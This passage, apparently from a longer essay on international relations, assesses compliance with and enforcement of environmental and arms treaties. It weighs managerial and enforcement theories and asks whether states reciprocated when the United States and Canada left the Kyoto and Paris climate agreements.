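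The example needs correcting, however, because soon after the article appeared, Russian scientists disclosed that Soviet whaling fleets had falsified their reports for decades. Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham estimated in 2014 that these fleets had killed about 534,000 whales after the Second World War and failed to report about 179,000 of them. The legal quotas were still too high, so compliance would not have saved the whales. But the evidence of compliance came partly from a violator's own figures, which is a risk in any treaty that relies on national reports.

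### The managerial view

Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Chayes, a former Under Secretary of the US Air Force, were the best-known advocates of what critics called the managerial school. Its members hold that states mostly intend to keep their treaties, and that other parties should usually treat a violation as a problem to solve together.

Chayes and Chayes doubted that anyone could measure how often states comply. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how a statistician should weigh the invasions against the borders it respected. They therefore adopted the working assumption that states tend to comply, and argued that it was more useful for designing treaties than the assumption that states break their word whenever it benefits them.

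They gave several reasons for finding it plausible. Governments don't have time to reconsider every commitment every day. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow it as they follow other rules, and an official who wants to break it openly has to persuade the rest. Governments also help to write the treaties they join. Before the 1985 ozone convention, the US State Department drafted the American position and nine other bodies, including the Department of Energy and NASA, cleared it. A process like this gives officials many chances to remove obligations that their country could not meet.

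They argue that legal obligation also matters. If no treaty had restricted missile defences, the United States would have answered a new Soviet system with some limited military or political move. But a 1972 treaty between the two countries restricted such systems, and breaching it by building one would have damaged their whole relationship. This part of the argument is closer to Axelrod and Keohane's than it first appears, because a state that expects a breach to damage its relations has a self-interested reason to comply.

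Chayes and Chayes usually attributed noncompliance to one of three causes, the first of which is ambiguous treaty language. For example, the GATT banned import quotas, so American trade lawyers arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their own sales to the United States "voluntarily". It is debatable whether this broke the rules.

A second cause is lack of capacity, which Keohane, Haas and Levy also emphasised in *Institutions for the Earth*. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully met their duty to report CFC consumption. Most of the rest were developing countries, and a group of experts found that they lacked the knowledge to collect the data.

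The third cause is that social and economic changes take years, so a country that is behind today may be on its way to complying.

Chayes and Chayes also questioned whether a treaty needs perfect compliance. For example, American drivers exceed the speed limit on big highways by perhaps ten miles an hour, and the police mostly leave them alone. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that clearly broke the 1972 missile treaty. The United States protested for years and made further arms control depend partly on the outcome, but it kept the treaty in force. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

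Their preferred remedies were better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing. They thought openness could deter violations even without sanctions, because a state that expects to be caught has less to gain from cheating. Punishment is expensive and hard to organise, and only powerful states can impose it alone. They also quoted Axelrod's warning about an echo of retaliation, and thought such an echo could do far more harm than overlooking a minor violation. Oran Young, another member of the school, wrote that arrangements based on enforcement were "not of much use in international society".

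### Choosing treaties that are easy to keep

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally high and punishment rare, but denied that this made punishment unimportant. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She attends concerts there and in a district that still pays for full rehearsals, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments that know they can't enforce a demanding treaty may write an undemanding one and then obey it.

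To show why treaties that demand larger changes in behaviour, known as deeper treaties, need more enforcement, Downs and colleagues modelled two states that would each charge a tariff of 100% without an agreement. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same proportion. If one state cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a set number of periods, and both go back to high tariffs. The states are fairly patient, with a discount factor of 0.95. With the payoffs Downs and colleagues chose, two periods of punishment are needed to support a cut of only 5%. Even if the punishment lasts for ever, the states cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

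A simpler version with invented payoffs shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a cut of x per cent is worth x − x²/100 to each state in every period, and a state that cheats gains an extra x²/4 once. The punishment is long enough if the lost value of the treaty, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per period, at least equals the gain from cheating.

| Cut in tariffs | Value of treaty per period | Gain from cheating once | Periods of punishment needed |
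|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 6.25 | 2 |
| 20% | 16 | 100 | 8 |
| 40% | 24 | 400 | 41 |
| 50% | 25 | 625 | No length is enough |

If the punishment never ends, a cheat with a discount factor of 0.95 loses 19 times the treaty's value per period, because 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19. At a cut of 50% this loss is 475, which is less than the 625 the cheat gains. Moving from a 5% cut to a 50% cut multiplies the gain from cheating by a hundred but the treaty's value by only about five.

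For Downs and colleagues, a punishment only has to make the violator lose at least as much as it gained from the violation, whether or not the punishment matches the offence or seems fair.

The 37% figure is illustrative and is not meant to describe real tariffs. In Harstad's pollution game, described earlier, endless punishment at the same δ would sustain the best possible level of abatement. The models share a more modest implication, that a state which gives up more to comply needs a stronger reason not to cheat. If so, good compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence that states would comply with deep ones.

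### The environmental cases

Downs and colleagues cited the Montreal Protocol as a treaty that required less than it seemed to. They relied on the arguments by Barrett and by Murdoch and Sandler described earlier, and added that most reductions in CFC emissions had come before ratification.

They found a clearer case of failure in fisheries. Eleven international commissions set catch limits with little enforcement, and members often ignored them. The worst offenders included developed countries that could have afforded to monitor their fleets. Their violations are hard to explain by ambiguous rules or lack of capacity. These countries had little reason to restrain their own crews if other countries' crews were going to break the rules. Enforcement became easier once coastal states gained control of fishing within 200 miles of their shores. But that reform worked by putting much of the sea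 under the authority of particular governments, so although it shows that enforcement is valuable, it doesn't show that states can enforce agreements on one another under anarchy.

Their account of the Mediterranean Action Plan is less persuasive. They called it an embarrassing failure because governments had reached consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. However, they did not estimate how polluted the sea would have been without the plan. They also cited illegal drift nets, but the ban on those nets was a European Union rule, and the EU has much stronger courts than most international organisations.

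Both schools cited the tanker rules as evidence, with some justification, because the rules required equipment that was easy to check and threatened detention for violations.

Some arms control treaties fit the enforcement view badly. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a class of weapons with no formal penalties for cheating. Downs and colleagues replied that such agreements may look deeper than they were, because they would be measured against the behaviour of a Soviet system that had disappeared. That doubt is reasonable for treaties signed as the Soviet Union was breaking up, but the missile treaty was signed four years before the Soviet Union ended.

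### A correlation of 0.74

Individual cases can be picked to suit an argument. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reported a more systematic test, in which he and two colleagues examined 50 multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or offered only non-binding arbitration. Five referred vaguely to "appropriate action" or similar. The other ten named a sanction, a procedure for imposing one, fines or enforcement through domestic law.

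The researchers scored each agreement separately on enforcement and depth. The correlation between the scores was 0.74, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Deeper agreements tended to have stronger enforcement, as the theory predicts.

The weakest part of the test is the measure of depth. In theory, depth is the difference between what a treaty requires and what states would have done without it. Downs and colleagues instead measured how much behaviour had changed since the agreement was signed, using published accounts of its impact. A country whose emissions were falling for other reasons could therefore make a shallow treaty look deep. The measure also mixes depth with success. If two treaties make the same demands but members obey only the one with sanctions, the one with sanctions scores as deeper. That result would suggest that enforcement works,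 but it would not show that governments add enforcement because a treaty is demanding.

The sample also has only ten agreements with clear sanctions, and these probably have a large influence on the correlation. They may also deal with problems that are easier to monitor, as in Mitchell's comparison of the ozone and wildlife treaties. Downs called the measure of depth crude and the data a small first step. The correlation is better evidence that enforcement matters than of how much it matters.

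Downs also pointed out that the rarity of punishment proves very little, because a threat that works does not have to be carried out. Informal settlements are just as hard to interpret, since a government may negotiate only because it fears what will happen if it refuses. The small number of sanctions therefore cannot show whether threats work, so managerialists cannot use it as evidence that threats are useless.

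### The managerial answer

Chayes and Chayes had partly anticipated the charge that states choose easy treaties. They agreed that governments may refuse strict rules if they doubt that others will comply, and that negotiators then settle for looser ones. But they saw the loose agreement as a start. The 1985 ozone convention contained no limits on CFCs, but governments added limits two years later and soon tightened them. European governments took similar steps on air pollution, signing a general convention in 1979 and adding limits on sulphur in 1985 and nitrogen oxides in 1988.

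The ozone treaties are a strong example of deepening, but they do not show which of the two views is right, because the trade restrictions and the fund for poor countries were introduced along with the stricter obligations.

Downs and his colleagues tested the strategy of starting with everyone and asking for little. From the same 50 agreements, they compared 14 that had begun with wide membership, soft obligations, decisions by near-consensus and no coercive enforcement with seven that had begun with a smaller group and much stronger enforcement, and had admitted other states later. The typical agreement in the second group had achieved significantly more, even after they allowed for its size, while nearly a third of the first group seemed to have achieved nothing. The seven had also increased their membership by an average of 308%, although a treaty with five members only has to grow to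 about twenty to reach this figure. With only seven agreements in the second group, and the same crude measure of depth, the comparison is suggestive at best.

States may also have less need than Downs supposed to choose between a small, deep treaty and a large, shallow one. Bernauer and colleagues point to a model by Michael Gilligan in which the trade-off exists only if all members must adopt the same policy. If states can accept different obligations, a treaty can admit a reluctant state without lowering everybody else's. The Montreal Protocol, for example, sets separate timetables for rich and poor countries. Bernauer and colleagues themselves find that monitoring and enforcement clauses do not deter states from joining. This finding applies only to treaties that governments managed to negotiate, and they acknowledge that the hardest problems may never have led to one.

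A better managerial argument is that some states want to comply but can't, and sanctions won't give them the trained inspectors they lack. Downs accepted that joint problem-solving was often best for the many agreements that need little enforcement, but he was suspicious of excuses for noncompliance. Negotiators sometimes leave a rule vague because they can't agree on it, and more talks may not settle what it means. A government's capacity also depends partly on how much it chooses to spend on officials and inspectors. And if violators receive money, other states may decide they don't need to hurry to comply.

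Russia's trouble with the Montreal Protocol shows how governments can combine assistance with enforcement. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. Its economy was in crisis, so its claim that it could not pay for the change was plausible. The parties offered financial help on the condition that Russia made progress and reported on it, and they restricted its exports of the chemicals. Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, several years late. The money was probably essential, since a trade restriction alone would not have paid for new factories, but the conditions gave Russia a reason to spend it as intended.

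### Did the treaties change anything?

The two schools disagree partly about what states would have done without their treaties. Nobody can observe that, so researchers estimate it by comparing members with non-members, or with their own earlier behaviour. The comparison is difficult because governments choose whether to join, and those already planning to cut pollution are the most likely to join.

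The parties to the 1985 Helsinki Protocol promised to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by 30% between 1980 and 1993. Together they cut emissions by more than half, but some had begun well before they signed. France, for example, was replacing coal and oil power stations with nuclear ones, largely to reduce its need for imported fuel.

In a 2005 study, Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova examined the effect of the 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions in 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994. Emissions fell substantially in the countries that ratified, but they found no effect of the protocol itself after allowing for the differences that made some countries more likely to ratify. Arild Aakvik and Sigve Tjøtta later studied 30 countries from 1960 to 2002 and also found no clear effect.

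Both studies cover few countries, so they could miss a modest effect, as well as any influence the protocol had on non-members. Britain refused to join, but in 1988 it accepted EU limits on sulphur from large power stations. If the protocol helped make those limits acceptable, it reduced British emissions too, and comparing members with non-members would understate its effect. Even so, it would be a mistake to credit the protocol with the whole fall in its members' emissions.

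The next protocol in the series, signed at Sofia in 1988, seems to have had a larger effect than the previous one, although it was less demanding. It required only that nitrogen oxide emissions return to their 1987 level by the end of 1994. Espen Bratberg, Tjøtta and Torgeir Øines compared changes in emissions before and after signing across 25 European countries, and estimated in 2005 that signatories cut their emissions by about 2.1% a year more than they would have otherwise, or about 19% over ten years. The method assumes that signatories and non-signatories would have followed similar trends without the protocol, which is doubtful because twelve of the signatories had also promised separately to cut emissions by about 30%, and some were already requiring catalytic converters on new cars.

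All 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first period formally complied with it. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that only nine of them had emitted more than their limits, and these made up the difference with credits or allowances from abroad. But Russia, Ukraine and other former communist countries had limits based on emissions in or around 1990, before their heavy industry collapsed. They could comply without any climate policy and still have large numbers of surplus allowances to sell.

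Estimates of what Kyoto changed range from very little to about 7%:

- Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) studied 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. To separate the effect of Kyoto from the reasons for joining it, they used membership of the International Criminal Court, which should reflect a government's general willingness to join treaties but have no direct effect on its emissions. They found that Kyoto limits reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%. They found no reduction in its carbon footprint, which includes the emissions from making its imports. The result is only as good as the assumption about the court, whose members may also have been more willing to adopt climate policies for reasons unrelated to Kyoto.
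- Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) built an artificial comparison for each of several major emitters by combining countries without binding limits, so that the combination matched the emitter's earlier emissions. They found very little evidence that the limits had reduced emissions. Nearly all rich countries had accepted limits, so there were few good comparisons to choose from.
- Nada Maamoun (2019) used a related method that also allows for unobserved influences shared by many countries, and estimated that emissions were about 7% lower than they would have been without Kyoto. This study faces the same shortage of similar countries without limits.

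The two estimates of 7% apply only to countries with limits, so world emissions need not have fallen by nearly as much. If Aichele and Felbermayr are right about imports, some production and its pollution moved elsewhere. It is also hard to separate Kyoto's effect from that of the EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005. European governments set up the market partly to meet their Kyoto limits, but they might have adopted some climate policy anyway.

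### Reviews of many treaties

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that covered treaties on many subjects. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant quantitative studies. According to Nautilus' interview with one of them, *Do International Treaties Work?*, only about 82 of these studies reported their results in enough detail to combine, and the final analysis covered 53 treaties.

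In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman reported consistent benefits from trade and finance treaties, but no measurable effect from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, shipping or security. They found that outside trade and finance, the only design feature that looked likely to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing bodies. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) reported that clauses on complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

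This result seems to favor Downs over the managerialists, who emphasize openness, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. States may learn nothing from a transparency clause, and they can learn a great deal without one. The scientists who noticed the return of CFC-11, for example, were not part of the treaty's reporting system. As with Downs's correlation, the treaties with sanctions may also deal with easier problems.

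A more basic limitation is that the combined result doesn't measure how many tons of pollution a typical environmental treaty prevents. To combine studies of outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result to a Z-statistic, which compares an estimate with its uncertainty. A small effect measured precisely can therefore have a larger Z-statistic than an important one estimated from poor data. The original plan for the review, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the project began with health, so the environmental evidence was only one part of a much wider search.

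Poirier and Hoffman wrote that many of the treaties had either failed or lacked rigorous studies. Either could explain a finding of no measurable effect. The sample of 53 is tiny compared with the more than 250,000 treaties they estimate exist, although most of those are probably minor agreements that were unlikely to change much.

In the review, studies that measured change from the date of signing found the largest effects. Hoffman reports that ratification had much smaller effects and that a treaty's entry into legal force had none. He takes this as evidence that treaties work mainly through socialisation, meaning that governments adopt new standards as they negotiate. Downs could instead explain the result with the argument about easy treaties. If governments sign when they are already about to change their policies, behaviour will improve around the date of signing even if the treaty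 contributes nothing.

### Compliance as evidence of reciprocity

Axelrod and Keohane's theory predicts high compliance if each state expects to lose the cooperation of others when it violates an agreement. But compliance can also be high because a treaty only requires what states had already planned to do, or because officials obey it out of habit or respect for the law, so a compliance rate of 95% doesn't show which explanation is correct.

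Violations can be misleading too, because a state that misses a demanding target may still have made large cuts in the expectation that others would do the same. If the other parties tolerate the shortfall, they may be following Axelrod's advice to forgive, since the state tried hard, or they may be unwilling to bear the burden of punishing it.

To find evidence of reciprocity, researchers have to look at how members of burdensome treaties respond when others stop cooperating. If a state was complying only on condition that others did, it should reduce its own effort after a serious defection or find another way to punish the defector. If it was following its own interests or a settled rule, it should carry on much as before. Researchers can look for this difference in how other members responded when the United States and Canada left climate agreements.

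## What states do when others defect

The United States has abandoned climate agreements three times since 2001, and Canada has done so once. If reciprocity sustains climate cooperation, other governments should have responded by weakening their targets, dropping laws, withdrawing from agreements themselves or punishing the defectors in some other way. Energy policies take years to change, so the response may have been delayed, but enough time has passed for it to appear.

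### Kyoto without the United States

American politicians presented the first departure from the Kyoto Protocol as a matter of reciprocity. In July 1997, five months before governments agreed on the protocol, the US Senate resolved 95 to 0 that the country should not accept limits on its emissions unless developing countries accepted limits in the same period. When President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, he too objected that developing countries faced no limits, and added that it would harm the American economy. It is hard to tell how sincere the objection about developing countries was, because a government that did not want to cut its emissions could have made it too.

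The United States' rejection of the Kyoto Protocol nearly kept it from taking effect. At least 55 states had to ratify, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States had produced 36%, so the others could not reach the threshold without Russia, which had produced 17%, and could hardly reach it without Japan, which had produced 8.5%.

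Other governments went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States rejected it. The European Union and its members ratified it in May 2002, Japan in June and Canada in December. Russia followed in November 2004, after the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect the next February. None of these governments formally weakened its target in response to the American decision, and in 2003 the EU passed the law that created its carbon market.

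Australia came closest to reciprocating. Its prime minister, John Howard, refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol in June 2002, partly because it left out the United States and the large developing countries, but said that Australia would meet its target anyway. A new Labor government ratified it in December 2007, within days of taking office, although American policy had not changed.

The remaining members did make the treaty easier to keep. In negotiations during 2001, Japan won the right to count forest growth worth up to 13 million tons of carbon a year, nearly two-thirds of the cut it had promised, and Russia nearly doubled its forest allowance. These concessions are weak evidence of retaliation, because Japan had sought such credits before the American exit, which mainly gave it more bargaining power. The exit also made compliance cheaper for everyone else, since the likely largest buyer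 of emission credits had left the market. A government that thought only about its own costs therefore had an extra reason to stay.

### Kyoto's penalties and Canada's withdrawal

Kyoto's members set up a compliance committee whose enforcement branch could penalise countries. A country that exceeded its limit would have 1.3 times the excess deducted from its next allowance, have to produce a plan for catching up, and lose the right to sell emission allowances. A country that failed to measure or report its emissions properly could be shut out of emissions trading. These penalties fell only on the offender, unlike retaliation through extra pollution, which would harm other countries too.

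The branch did enforce the reporting rules, taking up eight cases between 2008 and 2012. It barred Greece from emissions trading for about seven months in 2008 because of faults in how the country counted its emissions, and it later suspended Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine, among others. These governments fixed their reporting and regained their trading rights. The branch never used the penalty for excess emissions, because the one large offender withdrew before it could be applied.

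Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2010 its emissions were about 17% above that level. It was on course to exceed its five-year limit by roughly 700 million tons. If it had stayed in the treaty and done nothing, the penalty would have taken about 910 million tons from its allowance for the next period. Buying enough credits to comply would have cost C$14 billion, according to Peter Kent, the environment minister. Canada gave notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the five-year period ended. It could also have stayed in the treaty and refused a limit for the next period, which would have left no allowance for the penalty to reduce.

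Canada's earlier conduct is some of the best evidence that governments set their targets by looking at one another. The political scientist Kathryn Harrison found that Canadian negotiators went to Kyoto with instructions to accept a target one percentage point weaker than Washington's. Canada accepted a cut of 6% and the United States one of 7%. In 2010 Canada adopted the American goal of cutting emissions to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020, and said that it would match whatever the United States finally enacted. Most of Canada's exports go to the United States, so Canadian firms had good reason to fear costs that their American competitors did not face. However, Canada was reciprocating only with the United States and not with the other members of the treaty.

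Other governments criticised Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol, but no other country withdrew or imposed sanctions. Japan and Russia refused new limits for the protocol's second period, from 2013 to 2020, but they had announced their refusal before Canada left. Japan objected to a treaty that put no limits on the United States or China.

The EU's 2020 climate target was an explicit policy of conditional cooperation. The EU promised to cut emissions by 20%, and offered to cut them by 30% if other rich countries made comparable efforts. It did not think they had, so it kept the target at 20%. Its emissions still fell by about 30%, partly because of the pandemic, so the condition may have affected the EU's target more than its emissions.

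### Leaving Paris twice

President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, and the country rejoined in February 2021 under President Joe Biden. No other party left. The other nineteen members of the G20 declared the agreement irreversible, although Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, said the American decision made his country less likely to ratify. Turkey ratified in October 2021, after the United States had returned. That sequence fits reciprocity, but Turkey had also been holding out for better access to climate funds.

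In September and October 2020, a few weeks before the United States left the Paris Agreement, China promised to become carbon neutral by 2060, and Japan and South Korea by 2050. Perhaps they expected Biden to win. At a summit Biden hosted in April 2021, the United States promised to halve its emissions by 2030. Around the same time, Japan raised its 2030 target from 26% to 46%, and Canada raised its target from 30% to at least 40%. These increases look more like reciprocity than the 2020 promises do, but all parties were due to update their targets before the Glasgow conference that November.

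The second US exit from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026. That month Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, including the UN climate convention, which the United States will leave in February 2027. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. American lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would require a new Senate vote.

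Governments were supposed to submit targets for 2035 by 10 February 2025, two weeks after the American notice. Few did, according to World Energy Data's *Only 15 countries have met the latest Paris agreement deadline*, but two weeks is too short for the delay to have been a response to the notice. The targets themselves are more informative. The four parties in the table announced theirs after Trump's election victory in November 2024, and all aim for net zero emissions by 2050. The last column gives the cut each would make by 2035 on a straight line from its 2030 target to zero in 2050. World Energy Data gives the 2035 figures for Japan and Britain.

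| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (from 2013) | 46% | 60% | 59.5% |
| European Union (from 1990) | 55% | 66.25–72.5% | 66.25% |
| Britain (from 1990) | 68% | 81% | 76% |
| Canada (from 2005) | 40–45% | 45–50% | 55–59% |

Japan and the EU stayed roughly on their existing paths, and Britain went further. Canada, which depends most on the United States, fell behind. Canada also scrapped its carbon charge on consumers in April 2025, soon after the United States gave notice that it would leave the Paris Agreement, but the opposition had been campaigning against the charge for two years.

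China announced its first target for an absolute cut in emissions in September 2025, a day after Trump told the United Nations that climate change was a con job. The target is 7 to 10% below peak emissions by 2035. But only about a third of countries had submitted new pledges around that time, according to USC Dornsife's *Trump's words aren't stopping many countries from setting higher climate goals*. Asia Times reports that many oil-producing countries had missed the deadline and that Qatar had not updated its pledge since 2021. These governments had an interest in weak climate policy long before Trump returned, so their delay may have little to do with him.

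In June 2026 China, the EU and Canada hosted a climate meeting in Brussels, where China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said that the process would not stop or slow down because some countries stayed away, according to the Thai news site RYT9. The United States sent no delegation to that year's main UN climate conference, COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, in November. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, counted 197 nations represented, which is the number of parties to the convention without the United States. Nevitt (2026), in *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, expected observers to judge the conference mainly by who filled the space the Americans had left. But attending a conference requires little of a government, and it can attend while quietly easing its policies at home.

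Governments may also have held back because they expected the United States to return. American Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and those who went to Antalya promised that their country would rejoin Paris "with humility", as Volcovici (2026) reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*. They had no power to make that happen, and Naharnet's *Democrats attend UN climate talks* (2026) describes countries learning to "stop waiting for Washington". Still, a state that expects a defector back in three years has little to gain from dismantling policies that took ten years to build. Such patience is compatible with reciprocity, but so far indifference would have produced the same behaviour.

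Nobody punished the United States through trade either. In August 2025 the EU promised it more flexibility over the carbon border charge, which is closer to a reward than a punishment.

The American exit may do more damage by reducing aid. Gelles and Friedman report that the United States has stopped funding to help vulnerable countries cope with climate change, and many developing countries have made part of their pledges conditional on foreign help. Indonesia promised in 2022 to hold its 2030 emissions about 32% below their projected level on its own, and 43% below with assistance. If the assistance does not arrive, Indonesia can make the smaller cut without breaking its pledge or retaliating against anyone.

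### Aklin and Mildenberger's test

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that this kind of record should make scholars doubt that climate politics is a free-rider problem. They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers.

Aklin and Mildenberger distinguished more nuanced claims from the strong claim that governments match one another's policies and do little unless a treaty keeps others from free riding. They found that in many important cases governments had adopted climate policies regardless of what others did, and whether or not such a treaty was in force. For example, Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Sweden and Norway did so in 1991, before the first climate treaty existed.

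A weaker version of the claim is only that fear of free riding makes governments do less than they otherwise would. Aklin and Mildenberger object that the evidence can't distinguish this from another explanation, which they call distributive conflict. Climate policy creates winners and losers within each country. If coal companies, their workers and their customers are stronger than the makers of wind turbines and the voters who want a safer climate, the government will do little. A weak carbon tax could therefore result from either fear of free riding or distributive conflict.

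Domestic political conflict explains the timing of many changes that reciprocity does not. The United States left, rejoined and again left the Paris Agreement after elections, and Australia ratified the Kyoto Protocol after one. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014 after another change of government, not in response to any foreign defection.

But the two explanations overlap more than the debate suggests, because what other countries do affects who loses at home. A coal mine loses from a carbon price however many countries adopt one, but a steelworks loses much less if all its foreign competitors pay it too, and might then tolerate it. Action abroad can therefore split the domestic opposition. A minister who gives in to the steel industry appears to be responding only to domestic pressure, although the industry is responding to other countries' policies.

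### Owners of threatened assets

In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale (2020) extended the domestic explanation by considering whose property is at stake. They distinguished "climate-forcing" assets, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, which lose value if governments cut emissions, from "climate-vulnerable" assets, such as coastal houses and fisheries, which lose value if governments don't. An owner who can't easily switch to other assets may fight for the survival of a business or a town, not just for a somewhat larger share of the gains.

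In their theory, an owner's political power depends on the value of its assets, so policy can change the balance of power. If a government supports solar power for ten years, coal companies become poorer and have less to spend on lobbying, which makes the next law easier to pass. Blocking the first law has the opposite effect. In a repeated game, cooperation lasts because each government expects others to respond to what it does. In this theory, a policy can last because it weakens its domestic opponents, so a foreign government's withdrawal would matter little once that process was under way.

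Colgan and colleagues also separate obstruction from free riding. A free rider is happy for other countries to cut their emissions. But suppose an oil exporter earns $200 billion a year, and climate policies elsewhere would reduce its sales by a tenth and spare it $2 billion a year in climate damage. The exporter would lose $18 billion a year overall, so it has reason to block those policies, which puts it in Deadlock with the rest of the world. Their example is Saudi Arabia, which worked to undermine the scientific report behind the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The later fight over the shipping rules, in 2025 and 2026, also fits their argument well.

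The other half of the theory, about the owners of vulnerable assets, has less support. A critique published by E-IR, a website on international relations, finds little evidence that these owners have ever determined a country's position. The low-lying Netherlands has been fairly unambitious on climate policy. The Maldives, which is even more exposed, has campaigned effectively at the UN but has done less at home. Colgan and colleagues could answer that their theory concerns changes over time and that the damage is still growing, but this would make this half of the theory hard to test now.

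### What free riding does predict

In *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* (2023), Kennard and Schnakenberg replied that Aklin and Mildenberger had tested the wrong predictions. Standard models of free riding do not imply that governments match one another's policies, or that they do nothing without a treaty. If so, the absence of both patterns does not show whether free riding is the problem.

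The abatement game shows why, if abatement is counted from no policy at all instead of from business as usual. Each unit is still worth c to a country, and abating a units costs it ba²/2, so its payoff is

c × (a + the others' abatement) − ba²/2.

One more unit of abatement brings the country a benefit of c and costs it ba, so it does best to choose a = c/b, however much the others abate. If c = 2 and b = 1, it abates 2 units whether the rest of the world abates 100 units or none. It does not change its abatement if the United States leaves a treaty, and it has a climate policy even if there is no treaty. It is still free riding, because it ignores the benefit of its abatement to other countries. With ten such countries, the best amount for the group would be 20 units each.

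Other versions predict the opposite of reciprocity. Suppose the value of another unit falls as total abatement rises, say to 12 minus the total, and b = 1. A country then abates half the difference between 12 and the others' abatement. If the others cut back from 6 units to 4, it raises its own abatement from 3 to 4, making up for part of the defection. Harstad describes a similar effect over time, in which a country may emit more today because the extra gas in the air will induce others to emit less later.

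Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the logic, but their reply does not save the reciprocity argument. Reciprocity is supposed to raise abatement above c/b by making each state's effort depend on the others', so if the argument holds, the other states should cut back after a serious defection. If they don't, it may be because they were only ever doing what suited them individually. The record of withdrawals is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that reciprocity sustains climate policy than against the claim that states free ride.

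Aklin and Mildenberger replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). If the model predicts neither matching nor inaction, its defenders should say what evidence would count against it.

A country's size may affect how much it does to cut emissions. A country that suffers a fifth of the world's climate damage should be willing to pay twice as much to avoid a ton of emissions as one that suffers a tenth. Cuicui Chen and Richard Zeckhauser found that larger countries pledged more before the Paris conference, relative to their incomes and past emissions. Robert Schmidt, Moritz Drupp and colleagues did not find this pattern in countries' 2020 carbon prices after allowing for many other influences. Carbon prices reflect what governments do better than pledges do, but they omit subsidies and regulations, so neither result is conclusive.

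*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* suggests why members might not retaliate even if they want to. Under what it calls collective reciprocity, a defector risks only the failure of the whole treaty. One departure seldom makes a large treaty fail, so the threat is weak. Under club reciprocity, the other members withhold a benefit from the defector alone. The paper finds no effect of Kyoto or Paris on emissions, but a sharp fall in hydrofluorocarbons among countries that joined the Kigali Amendment, which built on the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. This contrast supports the argument, though hydrofluorocarbons are also much easier to replace than coal and oil.

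### Do policies move together?

Case histories cover only a few large departures. Statistical studies have looked for smaller adjustments across many countries.

In a 2025 study, Sam Rowan tested whether countries had responded to one another's Paris targets when they submitted new ones before the Glasgow climate summit. He used the 112 countries whose targets could be quantified for both rounds, of which 73 strengthened their targets, nine kept them and 30 weakened them. He converted every target into a percentage change from 2010 emissions, then tested whether countries set stronger targets in 2021 if their partners had set strong ones in 2015, controlling for each country's own 2015 target.

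Rowan found that when a country's trading partners had targets that were one percentage point stronger on average, its own new target was about one point stronger (1.01, with a margin of error from 0.40 to 1.63). One would expect the opposite if governments used their partners' efforts to gain a competitive advantage. The targets of partners that belonged to many of the same international organisations also seemed to matter. When Rowan included both kinds of tie, the effect of trade was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of shared membership usually remained significant. Rowan concluded that governments cooperate conditionally with states they already know well.

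The result is weaker than it first appears, because neither effect was statistically significant when Rowan allowed for differences between regions. Countries in the same region trade with one another, join the same organisations and often have similar politics. The test also covers one round of promises, and measures how countries responded to strong targets in 2015, not to the later American withdrawal.

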